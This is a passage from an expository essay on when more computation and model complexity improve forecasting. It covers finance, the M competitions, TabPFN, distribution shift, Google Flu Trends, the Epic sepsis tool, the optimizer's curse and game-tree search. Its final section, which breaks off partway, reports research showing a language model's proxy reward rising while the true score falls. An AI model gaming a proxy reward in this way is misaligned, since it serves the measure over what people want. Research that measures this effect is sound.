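Under these assumptions, a gigantic model is harmless mainly because it predicts almost nothing. Large models do better when a few broad patterns carry most of the signal, as in photographs, because fitting then recovers those patterns and spreads the noise thinly over everything else. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the data is a prior, so it suits some problems better than others.

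### The virtue of complexity in stock returns

The most disputed use of double descent is in finance. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are. They start with 15 monthly predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and last month's return. To make a feature, they multiply each predictor by a random number, add the results and take the sine of the total. They repeat this with new random numbers to get up to 12,000 features. They fit these features to only the last 12 months of US stock market returns, forecast the next month's return and hold more of the market when the forecast is high.

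This strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 over most of a century, and performance rose with the number of features. Kelly reasons that nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, so more features approximate it more closely, and past the peak they no longer add much variance. In slides, Kelly advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), by the same researchers, reports the pattern in bonds, currencies, commodities and other markets, even with fewer than twenty observations. If they are right, extra computation can produce useful forecasts from a single year of data.

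*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gives a more mundane explanation. Any regression with more features than observations forecasts with a weighted average of the returns in its sample. Past months get more weight the more closely their predictors resemble the current ones. Interest rates and similar predictors change slowly, so the most recent months nearly always get the highest weights. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue and bets more when the predictors have been calm, because the weights are then larger.

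Nagel built such a strategy directly. It gives the latest month a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, against 0.26 for the strategy with 12,000 features. This ratio divides the return that the market doesn't explain by the variability of that return. Controlling for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the complex one's extra return, and the rest was statistically insignificant.

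Nagel tested whether the regression had learned from its data that momentum is profitable by altering the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A method that learned from its sample would have dropped the momentum bets, but the complex regression kept making them, and its information ratio fell to −0.19 (only borderline significant, with a t-statistic of −1.8). Nagel also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that changed just as slowly but carried little information about returns, and the strategy did almost as well as before. These tests make it hard to believe that the regression found anything in its 12 months of data beyond the momentum built into the method.

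Other critics come to similar conclusions. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that a plain 12-month average of returns has a 97.5% correlation with the complex forecasts when the penalty is large. Guo and colleagues added an intercept to the regression, which Kelly's team had left out, so that the average return had a term of its own. They got these Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
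|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Timing by the average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Timing by 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Timing by 12,000 features, penalty chosen from past data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Since 1975, an investor would have done better holding the market than using any of the timing strategies. When Guo and colleagues used past data to set the penalty, they got the largest one available in nearly half of the months, which reduces the forecast to the historical average. The typical model with 12,000 features behaved as if it had about 2.5 free parameters. Guo and colleagues also paired the returns with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, and about two thirds of these mismatched runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run with the correct periods.

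Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings, and they distinguish the number of parameters from "effective" complexity. Their more interesting defence is in Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. A failed forecast, they point out, may only mean that the sample was too small for the model to find a real pattern. They calculate a quantity L, which measures how much noise a fitting method absorbs and depends only on the predictors. Then

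true predictability ≥ (measured predictability + L) / (1 + L)

where predictability is the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, and is negative if the forecast does more harm than good. With L = 0.5, a model fitted to pure noise should score −0.5. If it scores −0.2, the formula puts true predictability at 0.3/1.5, or 20%.

For monthly US market returns, Chen and colleagues get a lower bound on predictability of at least 20%, while the best models achieve 1–2%. If the bound is right, an investor who knew the true pattern could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.7, more than three times the market's historical ratio. However, the formula assumes noise of constant variance, and stock market volatility changes from year to year. If returns vary more in the test months than in the training months, the formula can show predictability where there is none. It seems safer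 to treat the 20% as a puzzle than as an estimate of what better priors could gain.

The critics' case is strongest for timing the whole market with a year of data. Choosing among thousands of individual stocks provides far more observations, and Nagel accepts that a complex model may learn something real there. For stock selection, the dispute is partly about which kind of complexity works. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a dense model, which uses every feature a little, with a sparse one, which uses only some. The sparse model eventually reached a higher Sharpe ratio, but with 180 months of data it was still behind at 1,000 features per observation, so a comparison that stopped there would have favored the dense model.

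### Learning across thousands of series

Forecasters can also get a better prior from data on other series. Five weeks of sales are not enough to predict how a new toy will sell in December, but a shop can estimate that from the records of a thousand older toys. In cross-learning, forecasters fit one model to many series instead of a separate model to each. A formula with 50 weights has too many to estimate reliably from one series of 40 months, but 1,000 similar series supply 40,000 months of data. Pooling them adds some bias wherever the series differ.

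The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982, show when complex models forecast better than simple ones. After the first three, the organisers concluded that sophisticated statistical methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series from business, economics, demography and other fields. Its main benchmark averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, a method that forecasts from past values and gives recent ones the most weight. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid that used exponential smoothing for each series and a neural network trained across many of them, with an error nearly 10% below the benchmark's. But all six entries that relied purely on machine learning were less accurate than the benchmark, and only one was more accurate than a naive forecast that repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment.

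Machine learning did much better in M5, two years later. The 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. The winner, a student, averaged several models built from boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The models learned from many products at once and also used prices and the calendar. The winning error was 22% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store. The main reason for the improvement is probably that the M5 series had much more in common than those in M4, since a holiday or a price cut affects many products in similar ways.

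Still, only 7.5% of the teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The winner's lead was also only about 3% for a single product in a single store, much smaller than for total sales. Most products sell at most a few units a day, and whether a store sells one or two on a given day is largely chance.

M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, returned to financial markets. Each month, teams estimated the chance that each of 100 stocks and funds would rank in the top fifth by return, the next fifth and so on. The baseline gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. About a quarter of the 163 teams beat it over the year, and the best forecaster's error was only about 2% lower than the baseline's. The teams also invested, and fewer than a third beat an equal split across the 100 assets. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from M6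 that predicting well is different from making profitable decisions. The entrants could use decades of data on thousands of assets, so a shortage of series to learn from can't explain the poor results.

### TabPFN and synthetic data

TabPFN, a neural network that Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues at the University of Freiburg introduced in 2022, makes predictions from small tables after training on artificial ones. To make each artificial table, a program draws a random system of causes and effects, runs random numbers through it and records some of the quantities as columns, one of which holds the answers. Training hides the answers in some rows and adjusts the network until it predicts them well from the rest of the table. The 2025 version was trained on more than 100 million such tables.

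The developers then freeze the network. To predict which of 50 new patients will respond to a drug, a doctor gives it the data for those patients and a table of 200 earlier patients with their outcomes. The network returns all 50 predictions in one pass. Its weights don't have to be fitted to the 200 patients, because it has in effect already learned how to do statistics on small tables.

This is closely related to Parpart and colleagues' argument. On average over the synthetic tables, the best-scoring predictions are Bayesian ones that use the table-generating program as the prior. The program produces simple systems of causes more often than complicated ones, so the network favours simple explanations until the data support something else. It can make cautious forecasts from tables with few rows and detailed forecasts from tables with many, without anyone having to choose θ.

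In *Nature* in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a set of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. Version 2.5, which the company Prior Labs released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows. With both programs at their default settings, it beat XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, on every classification table of up to 10,000 rows in the benchmark TabArena, and on 87% of larger tables. TabArena's simple baselines, linear models and nearest-neighbour prediction (which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases), rank near the bottom.

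So extra computation can improve predictions from a small table if someone does it beforehand on suitable practice problems. It's less clear how far this overturns the older results, because TabArena's tables have at least several hundred rows, far more than most of the 1999 environments, and the benchmark doesn't include take-the-best or tallying. A better prior also can't help much when the table lacks the relevant facts, as the bail records probably did.

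### Pretrained time-series models and language models

Pretrained time-series models do something similar for forecasting. Amazon's Chronos rescales a series, sorts its values into bins and treats the bins like words. A language-model network learns to predict the next bin from the earlier ones, and sampling from it repeatedly gives a range of possible futures. Google's TimesFM instead reads the values in blocks. Both models learn from large, varied collections of series, so they can forecast a new series without further training.

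In 2024, Chronos's developers tested it on 27 data sets that it had not been trained on. Its largest version was about as accurate as neural networks trained on each data set separately. Its average error was a little under a fifth lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which needs no training and repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, for example by using last Monday's sales as the forecast for next Monday.

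On some series, the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is very hard to beat. Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed in 2022 that it predicted exchange rates better than several neural networks designed for long forecasts, including some with the same basic architecture as language models. An exchange rate behaves much like a random walk, in which each change is unrelated to the ones before. If it is one, the last value is the best available forecast, and a network that departs from it only adds variance. Pretraining on other series can at most teach a model to repeat the last value in such cases.

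Language models can also forecast numbers directly. LLMTime, a 2023 method, writes a series as digits and has the model continue the text. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, consider this a poor use of a language model because training on text doesn't reliably teach it how values depend on earlier ones. They cite controlled tests in which models from 2024 reasoned about time series only slightly better than chance. Current models are much stronger, but an August 2026 survey of the field by Xu and colleagues still found no good evidence that language models extend a numerical series more accurately than specialised methods.

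Part of the earlier enthusiasm came from systems that feed a time series into a language model with some added layers. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues took three of these systems and removed the language model or replaced it with a single simple layer. The cut-down versions did better than the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 of 26 for another and 19 of 26 for the third. They also needed far less computing, so the language model in these systems mostly added computation without improving the results.

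A language model is more useful when some of the relevant information is in words. For example, a factory's manager might write in an email that it will close for repairs next week, which no one could predict from its past electricity use. To use such information, Nguyen and colleagues have a pretrained time-series model generate several continuations for the next stretch of the forecast. A language model reads the text and ranks them, the time-series model extends the promising ones, and the language model scores each finished forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text. Repeating this many times steers the search towards forecasts in which, say, electricity use drops during the repairs. Across two time-series models and four language models, the system consistently beat the same time-series model without the text. However, the language model only ranks and scores forecasts, so it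 can't add a shutdown if none of the continuations includes one.

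## When conditions change after learning

A method with plenty of data and a good prior can still fail under distribution shift, where the cases it predicts differ from the ones it learned from. The mix of cases may change, or the relationships between variables may change. If only the mix changes, as when a clinic starts to see older patients, a model that has learned how age affects risk can still be right. A change in the relationships is worse, because more data from the old conditions then only increase the model's confidence in a pattern that no longer holds.

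*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation. The outcome depends on two hidden causes, and the data contain one feature for each. The first feature always rises with its cause, but the second rises with its cause in the training data and falls with it in the new conditions. A regression on both features had about 18 times as much squared error in the new conditions as in training, whatever the sample size. A predictor that used only the first feature did about equally well in both settings.

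That predictor is less accurate in the old conditions because it leaves out a real cause. But in this simulation, leaving out the second cause adds only 1 to the squared error, while getting its direction wrong adds about 4 if the features follow their causes closely.

### When to leave a pattern out

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a forecaster should drop a pattern that is real in the training data. They split the best possible forecast into two parts:

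best forecast = ℓ(X) + g(X)

Here X is the recorded information, ℓ is a linear part that stays the same, and g is a nonlinear remainder that may change. Call the remainder g_s in the old conditions and g_t in the new ones. An ideal flexible model learns ℓ + g_s, and an ideal linear model learns only ℓ. Their Proposition 1 gives the difference between the two models' squared errors in the new conditions:

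flexible error − linear error = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ = ‖g_s‖² × (1 − 2A)

A is the average product of the old and new patterns, ⟨g_s, g_t⟩, divided by the average square of the old pattern, ‖g_s‖². It is 1 if the old pattern carries over in full, 0 if nothing of it remains, and negative if it reverses. The flexible model does worse whenever A is below one half.

Suppose the bakery's sales rise steadily with temperature, but are 2 loaves above the straight line on the coldest quarter and the hottest quarter of days, and 2 below it on the rest. The size of this pattern is 2² = 4. The baker opens a shop in another town, where the same pattern is only a quarter as strong, so A = 0.25. The flexible forecast predicts a deviation of 2 loaves when the true deviation is 0.5, so its squared error from this pattern is 1.5² = 2.25. The linear forecast predicts no deviation, so its squared error is 0.5²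 = 0.25. Carrying the pattern over therefore adds 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 to the squared error.

| A | Error from dropping the pattern | Error from keeping it | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 4 | 16 | 12 |

Another ten years of sales data from the first shop would only confirm that the deviation there is 2 loaves. With little data, the flexible model usually also has more variance, which raises the threshold. If its estimation error exceeds the linear model's by 1, A must be at least 0.5 + 1/(2 × 4) = 0.625.

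Lin and colleagues suggest that such patterns often come from unrecorded factors. Perhaps the first town attracts skiers in the cold and swimmers in the heat. Each visitor to the second town may buy as much bread, but if few visitors come, temperature is a much weaker predictor of sales.

The proposition assumes that temperatures are distributed the same way in both towns, that the linear part really is the same, and that squared error is the right measure. It is simple algebra, and Lin and colleagues do not estimate how often A falls below one half in practice. Linear models also fail in several cases:

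- The relationship that changes may itself be linear, as in the simulation with two causes.
- The new cases may come from a different part of a stable curve. A line fitted to days between 0 and 20 degrees can be badly wrong at 35.
- The curve may carry over, in which case leaving it out just loses accuracy.

If the baker knew that A was 0.25, the best forecast would use a quarter of the old pattern and be more accurate than the other two. But sales at the first shop contain no information about A. The usual test, which holds back a random part of the same records, compares the models under the old conditions, where A is 1 and the flexible model does predict better. Lin and colleagues recommend testing on whole hospitals, regions or periods left out of the training data. This works to the extent that future changes resemble past ones.

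### Google Flu Trends

Official American flu figures come out about a week late. In 2009, researchers at Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described a way to get estimates sooner. They chose 45 search queries out of 50 million and used how often people made those searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu. In a test on the 2007–2008 season, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

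Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google then updated the model to use about 160 search queries. The updated model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, in some cases by more than 50%. Google made two more updates before shutting the service down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends' whole record with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits that are flu-related will equal last week's official figure. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. The CDC later revises its figures, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly worse data. With the first published figures, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42, while a regression on last week's figure had an error of 0.24.

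The explanations for Google Flu Trends' errors mostly involve changing conditions. Google had trained the model on years in which flu came in winter, but the swine flu outbreak began in spring. The first two versions also got less accurate the longer they were in use. When flu was in the news, healthy people probably searched for it out of curiosity.

It is less clear that extra computation caused the failure. Google's model was itself a linear formula, so Proposition 1 doesn't describe its failure directly. The rule also used last week's official figure, which the model didn't. Simplicity alone didn't help, since a rule that copied the figure from a year earlier had an error of 0.73, almost twice Google's.

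More complex models did well when they had both official flu figures and Google's estimates. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, added Google's estimates to past flu levels in an adaptive model. Its errors on new weeks were 16% to 53% lower than those of a model that used past levels alone. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, gave a random forest the official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. Its mean squared error was 44% lower than Google's overall and 80% lower in 2012–2013, when Google's estimates were badly wrong. So the searches contained useful information, and the extra computation improved the estimates once recent official figures could correct the model.

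The CDC has since run yearly forecasting contests. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that in the earlier seasons, statistical models generally beat machine learning and models of how flu spreads, but that recently there has been no consistent difference. Combinations of many forecasts did best overall. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers had an AI system write programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, testing them on the preceding weeks before each forecast. Fourteen of the methods they compared, most of them the system's combinations of existing models, beat the official combined forecast. However, the comparison covered only three weeks, and the researchers made it after the outcomes were known.

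### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers about half of American patients, released a tool that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. The usual measure for such a tool is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

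Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, the AUC was 0.63. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the tool missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

Some of this drop came from measuring sepsis differently, not from the move to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria and a different time of onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong.

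The tool also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders predict sepsis well in old records but come too late to warn anyone. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted sets of features. But the first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, a fairly simple model by current standards, so the error seems to come more from the choice of features than from complexity.

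The tool also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals that the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic's more complex second version, from 2022, uses boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better in every system. It still produced many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

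This is a good counterexample to the idea that changing conditions always favour simple models. It doesn't show how much the complexity helped, because Epic changed the type of model, addressed the earlier problems with its method and added local tuning at once.

### Would a more capable reasoner adapt better?

A cleverer forecaster could help in two ways, by judging in advance which relationships will last and by noticing sooner when one has changed.

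The available data limit the second way. Suppose the second shop's daily sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, as the Saturday sales did. To tell a deviation of 0.5 loaves from one of 2, the baker needs a standard error of about half the gap, or 0.75. The standard error after n days is 10/√n, so this takes about 180 days. A brilliant analyst with only the sales figures would need about as long as a competent one. But an analyst who guessed that skiers and swimmers caused the pattern at the first shop could ask whether the second town gets any and, if it doesn't, drop the pattern on the first day.

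Critics used this sort of causal reasoning to find the problems with antibiotic orders and curious searchers, though mostly after the failures. It is less certain how well AI systems can reason this way. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), language models trained on simulated systems of causes and effects got better at causal questions about new systems, including ones with different topics and formats. *CausalFlip* (2026) argues that models can often score well on reasoning tests by relying on associations between words. Most such tests also describe the causes in the question, whereas a hospital's records don't mark which relationships are stable.

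There is better evidence about noticing changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models computer tasks and secretly changed something that a successful solution had relied on, such as by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and every task remained solvable. On the easiest set of tasks, average success fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97% to 75%, and that of Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the seven, fell from 65% to 24%. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, since the researchers kept only changed tasks it had solved at least once.

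Success on the original tasks didn't guarantee success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi 2.6 (95% against 93%) but fewer of the changed ones (62% against 75%). More reasoning effort, meaning more computation before each step, raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 42% to 62%. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

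When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, they recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. The models had often noticed signs of the change without using them. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok in only 47%.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) tests models on a task closer to forecasting. In each of a series of cases, a model has to choose the best of four actions. The best action depends on a hidden rule, which the model can investigate by testing cases of its own. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to work in the opposite direction. On a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect choice gets 100, the best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.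 The six models that had learned something useful lost 27 points on average right after the change, and none fully recovered. In 36% of the episodes analysed, the models described the rule the same way before and after it changed.

The four best models ranked in the same order for overall score and for identifying what had changed, which suggests that more capable models adapt better. The benchmark leaves out the largest models from the leading companies, which might do better still. But more testing alone didn't help, probably because the models chose uninformative tests. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to run more tests, the average number rose from 34 to 54 and scores fell by 2 points. When they let the models keep the results of past cases, scores rose by 9 points on average.

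Practice with changing conditions seems to help more than practice in stable ones. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary computer tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on unchanged tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it reached 60% on unchanged tasks and 29% on changed ones. *EvoBelief* (2026) instead changes how an agent stores what it learns. The agent keeps its beliefs about the environment as testable rules and withdraws a rule when it finds counterexamples, which helped it adapt to hidden changes.

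## Searching harder with mistaken estimates

Even when conditions stay the same, errors in a model can do more damage once someone uses the model to search. A shop that estimates the profit from 100 possible products and stocks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick a product whose profit it has overestimated. If it considers 1,000 products, its estimate for the chosen product will probably be even further off.

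### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose every option has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate.

| Options compared | Winner's average estimate | Winner's true value |
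|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

This happens with any unbiased estimates. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

Options of equal value are the worst case, because there is no better option to find. Smith and Winkler's paper understated the disappointment, and their 2007 correction gives an average of 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the decider picking the best one 73% of the time. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment is only 0.07. Shared errors also do less harm. If two plans for an oil field rely on the same overestimate of its oil, both look too good by a similar amount, so the error favours neither.

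Bidders at auctions suffer from a similar "winner's curse", because the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap suggests that the companies' estimates differed widely, though it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid.

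### Disappointment and real harm

Disappointment alone doesn't make the extra search a mistake. Suppose the options' true values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When true values and errors are both normally distributed and independent,

expected true value = average + (estimate − average) × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the winner is on average worth half its estimate. The best-looking of 10 options has an average estimate of 2.18 and a true value of 1.09. With 100 options, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The disappointment grows, but so does the true value, so the search still pays.

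Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates towards a prior before choosing. In this example, that means halving each estimate, which removes the average disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the choice stays the same.

Shrinking can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box gives the exact number of coins, 50. Each of the other nine labels gives the true number plus the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. These nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

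The nine labels have a standard deviation of 8.5, and the dice alone would produce about 8.2, so the boxes probably hold similar numbers of coins. If we estimate V from this small difference, the formula shrinks the highest label from 60 to about 49, and the box with 50 becomes the better choice. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, objects to this remedy by asking where the prior comes from. Here it came from the labels, though nine labels give only a rough idea of V. Someone who had assumed the boxes average 45 coins with a standard deviation of 10 would have shrunk the 60 only to 54 and picked the wrong box. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports the opposite mistake in simulations, where a standard prior shrank the estimates too much when the true effects were larger than the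 prior implied.

Extra search makes the outcome itself worse only if the errors are larger among the options that look best. Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to compare wing designs, whose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator scores 99.9% of designs exactly right. The other 0.1% have a feature that it handles wrongly, so it scores them 6 when their true quality is −5.

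| Designs searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −5.0 |

A test on 100 random designs would most likely find no errors, but a search through 10,000 almost always ends at one of the bad designs. Errors can mislead a search even when they aren't biased in one direction. In *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, random noise that was larger in one region drew the search there and lowered the true value of what it found.

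### Planning with an inaccurate model

Planning is also a search, through sequences of actions. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) asked how far ahead an agent should plan when it has learned the effects of its actions from limited data.

A discount factor γ controls how far ahead the agent looks by making a reward count for less the later it comes. The planning horizon is about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps. An agent with γ = 0 takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so errors in its beliefs about what happens next can't affect its choice. More plans could turn out to be best as the horizon gets longer. With little data, the agent may then choose a plan because of a chance pattern in its sample, just as a regression with too many weights fits noise.

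Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on what this costs. When the rewards are known but the effects of actions are not, their formula can be rearranged to say that, with high probability,

loss ≤ R × [(H − h) + 2h² × √(L/2n)]

H is the horizon over which rewards really count, R is the largest possible reward in one step, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of plans that could be best. The term H − h reflects the loss from being short-sighted, which falls as the agent looks further ahead. The other term reflects the loss from errors in the model, which grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon but falls as the data increase. If L stayed the same, four times as much data would double the planning horizon that minimises the limit.

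To test this, they generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. For each problem they simulated data sets of 5 to 50 short random walks, built a model from each set, and calculated the exactly optimal plan for that model. They then measured how well the plan did in the true problem, where rewards counted over about 100 steps. On average, the best discount factor was below 0.65, a horizon of about three steps, and it rose with more data.

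A faster computer couldn't have improved these plans, because the planning was already exact. But the random problems probably favour short horizons, because every action can lead to half of the situations and the effects of a choice therefore fade quickly, unlike the effects of starting a pension.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a problem where the model was accurate but too large to solve, so the agent had to sample possible futures. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead again worked best. The best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000, so extra computation helped when the agent used it for both more samples and greater depth.

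An agent can also learn how far ahead to plan. Jiang and colleagues had an agent choose its horizon by making plans of various lengths from two thirds of its data and testing them on the remaining third. At every sample size, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon. The agent in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how wrong its model is in each situation and plans fewer steps ahead where the errors are large. This made its learning significantly more efficient.

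### Deeper search in games

Most games are too long for a program to search to the end. The standard method, minimax, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with a rough evaluation, and assumes each player will choose their best-scoring move. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that for an infinite class of games, looking further ahead makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

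In one of the simplest such games, each player always has two moves, and whenever the choice matters, one move wins and the other loses. Suppose the program evaluates each position as a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If it looks one move ahead and breaks ties at random, it chooses the winning move 90% of the time.

Suppose the program now looks two moves ahead. After the winning move, both of the opponent's replies leave the program winning, and the move looks good only if the evaluation gets both positions right. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. After the losing move, one reply leaves the program winning and the other leaves it losing. This move looks good only if the evaluation gets the first position right and the second wrong, which has a chance of 9%. The gap between the two moves' chances of looking good has shrunk from 80 percentage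 points to 72, and the program now chooses correctly 86% of the time. At depths of three to seven moves, this falls to 83%, 77%, 73%, 67% and 64%. At great depths, both moves nearly always get the same score, so the program chooses correctly only about half the time.

Nau pointed out that chess and checkers don't seem to behave like this. Chess positions vary in how good they are, and the errors in evaluating them aren't independent. Related positions have similar values, since a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead a few moves later. Deeper search also finds captures and checkmates that a rough evaluation would miss. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that a model with graded values and a suitable description of the errors was enough to make the effect disappear. Still, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*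 that every game should have some positions from which deeper search makes play worse.

Minimax causes part of the problem because it treats uncertain evaluations as correct. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* tested a program that instead treats each evaluation as a probability of winning and combines the probabilities. This program avoided the problem in the games where minimax had it, and chose moves about as well as minimax in other games.

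### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score is only a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model gets better at earning that score.

Human judgments were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy using two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

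The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

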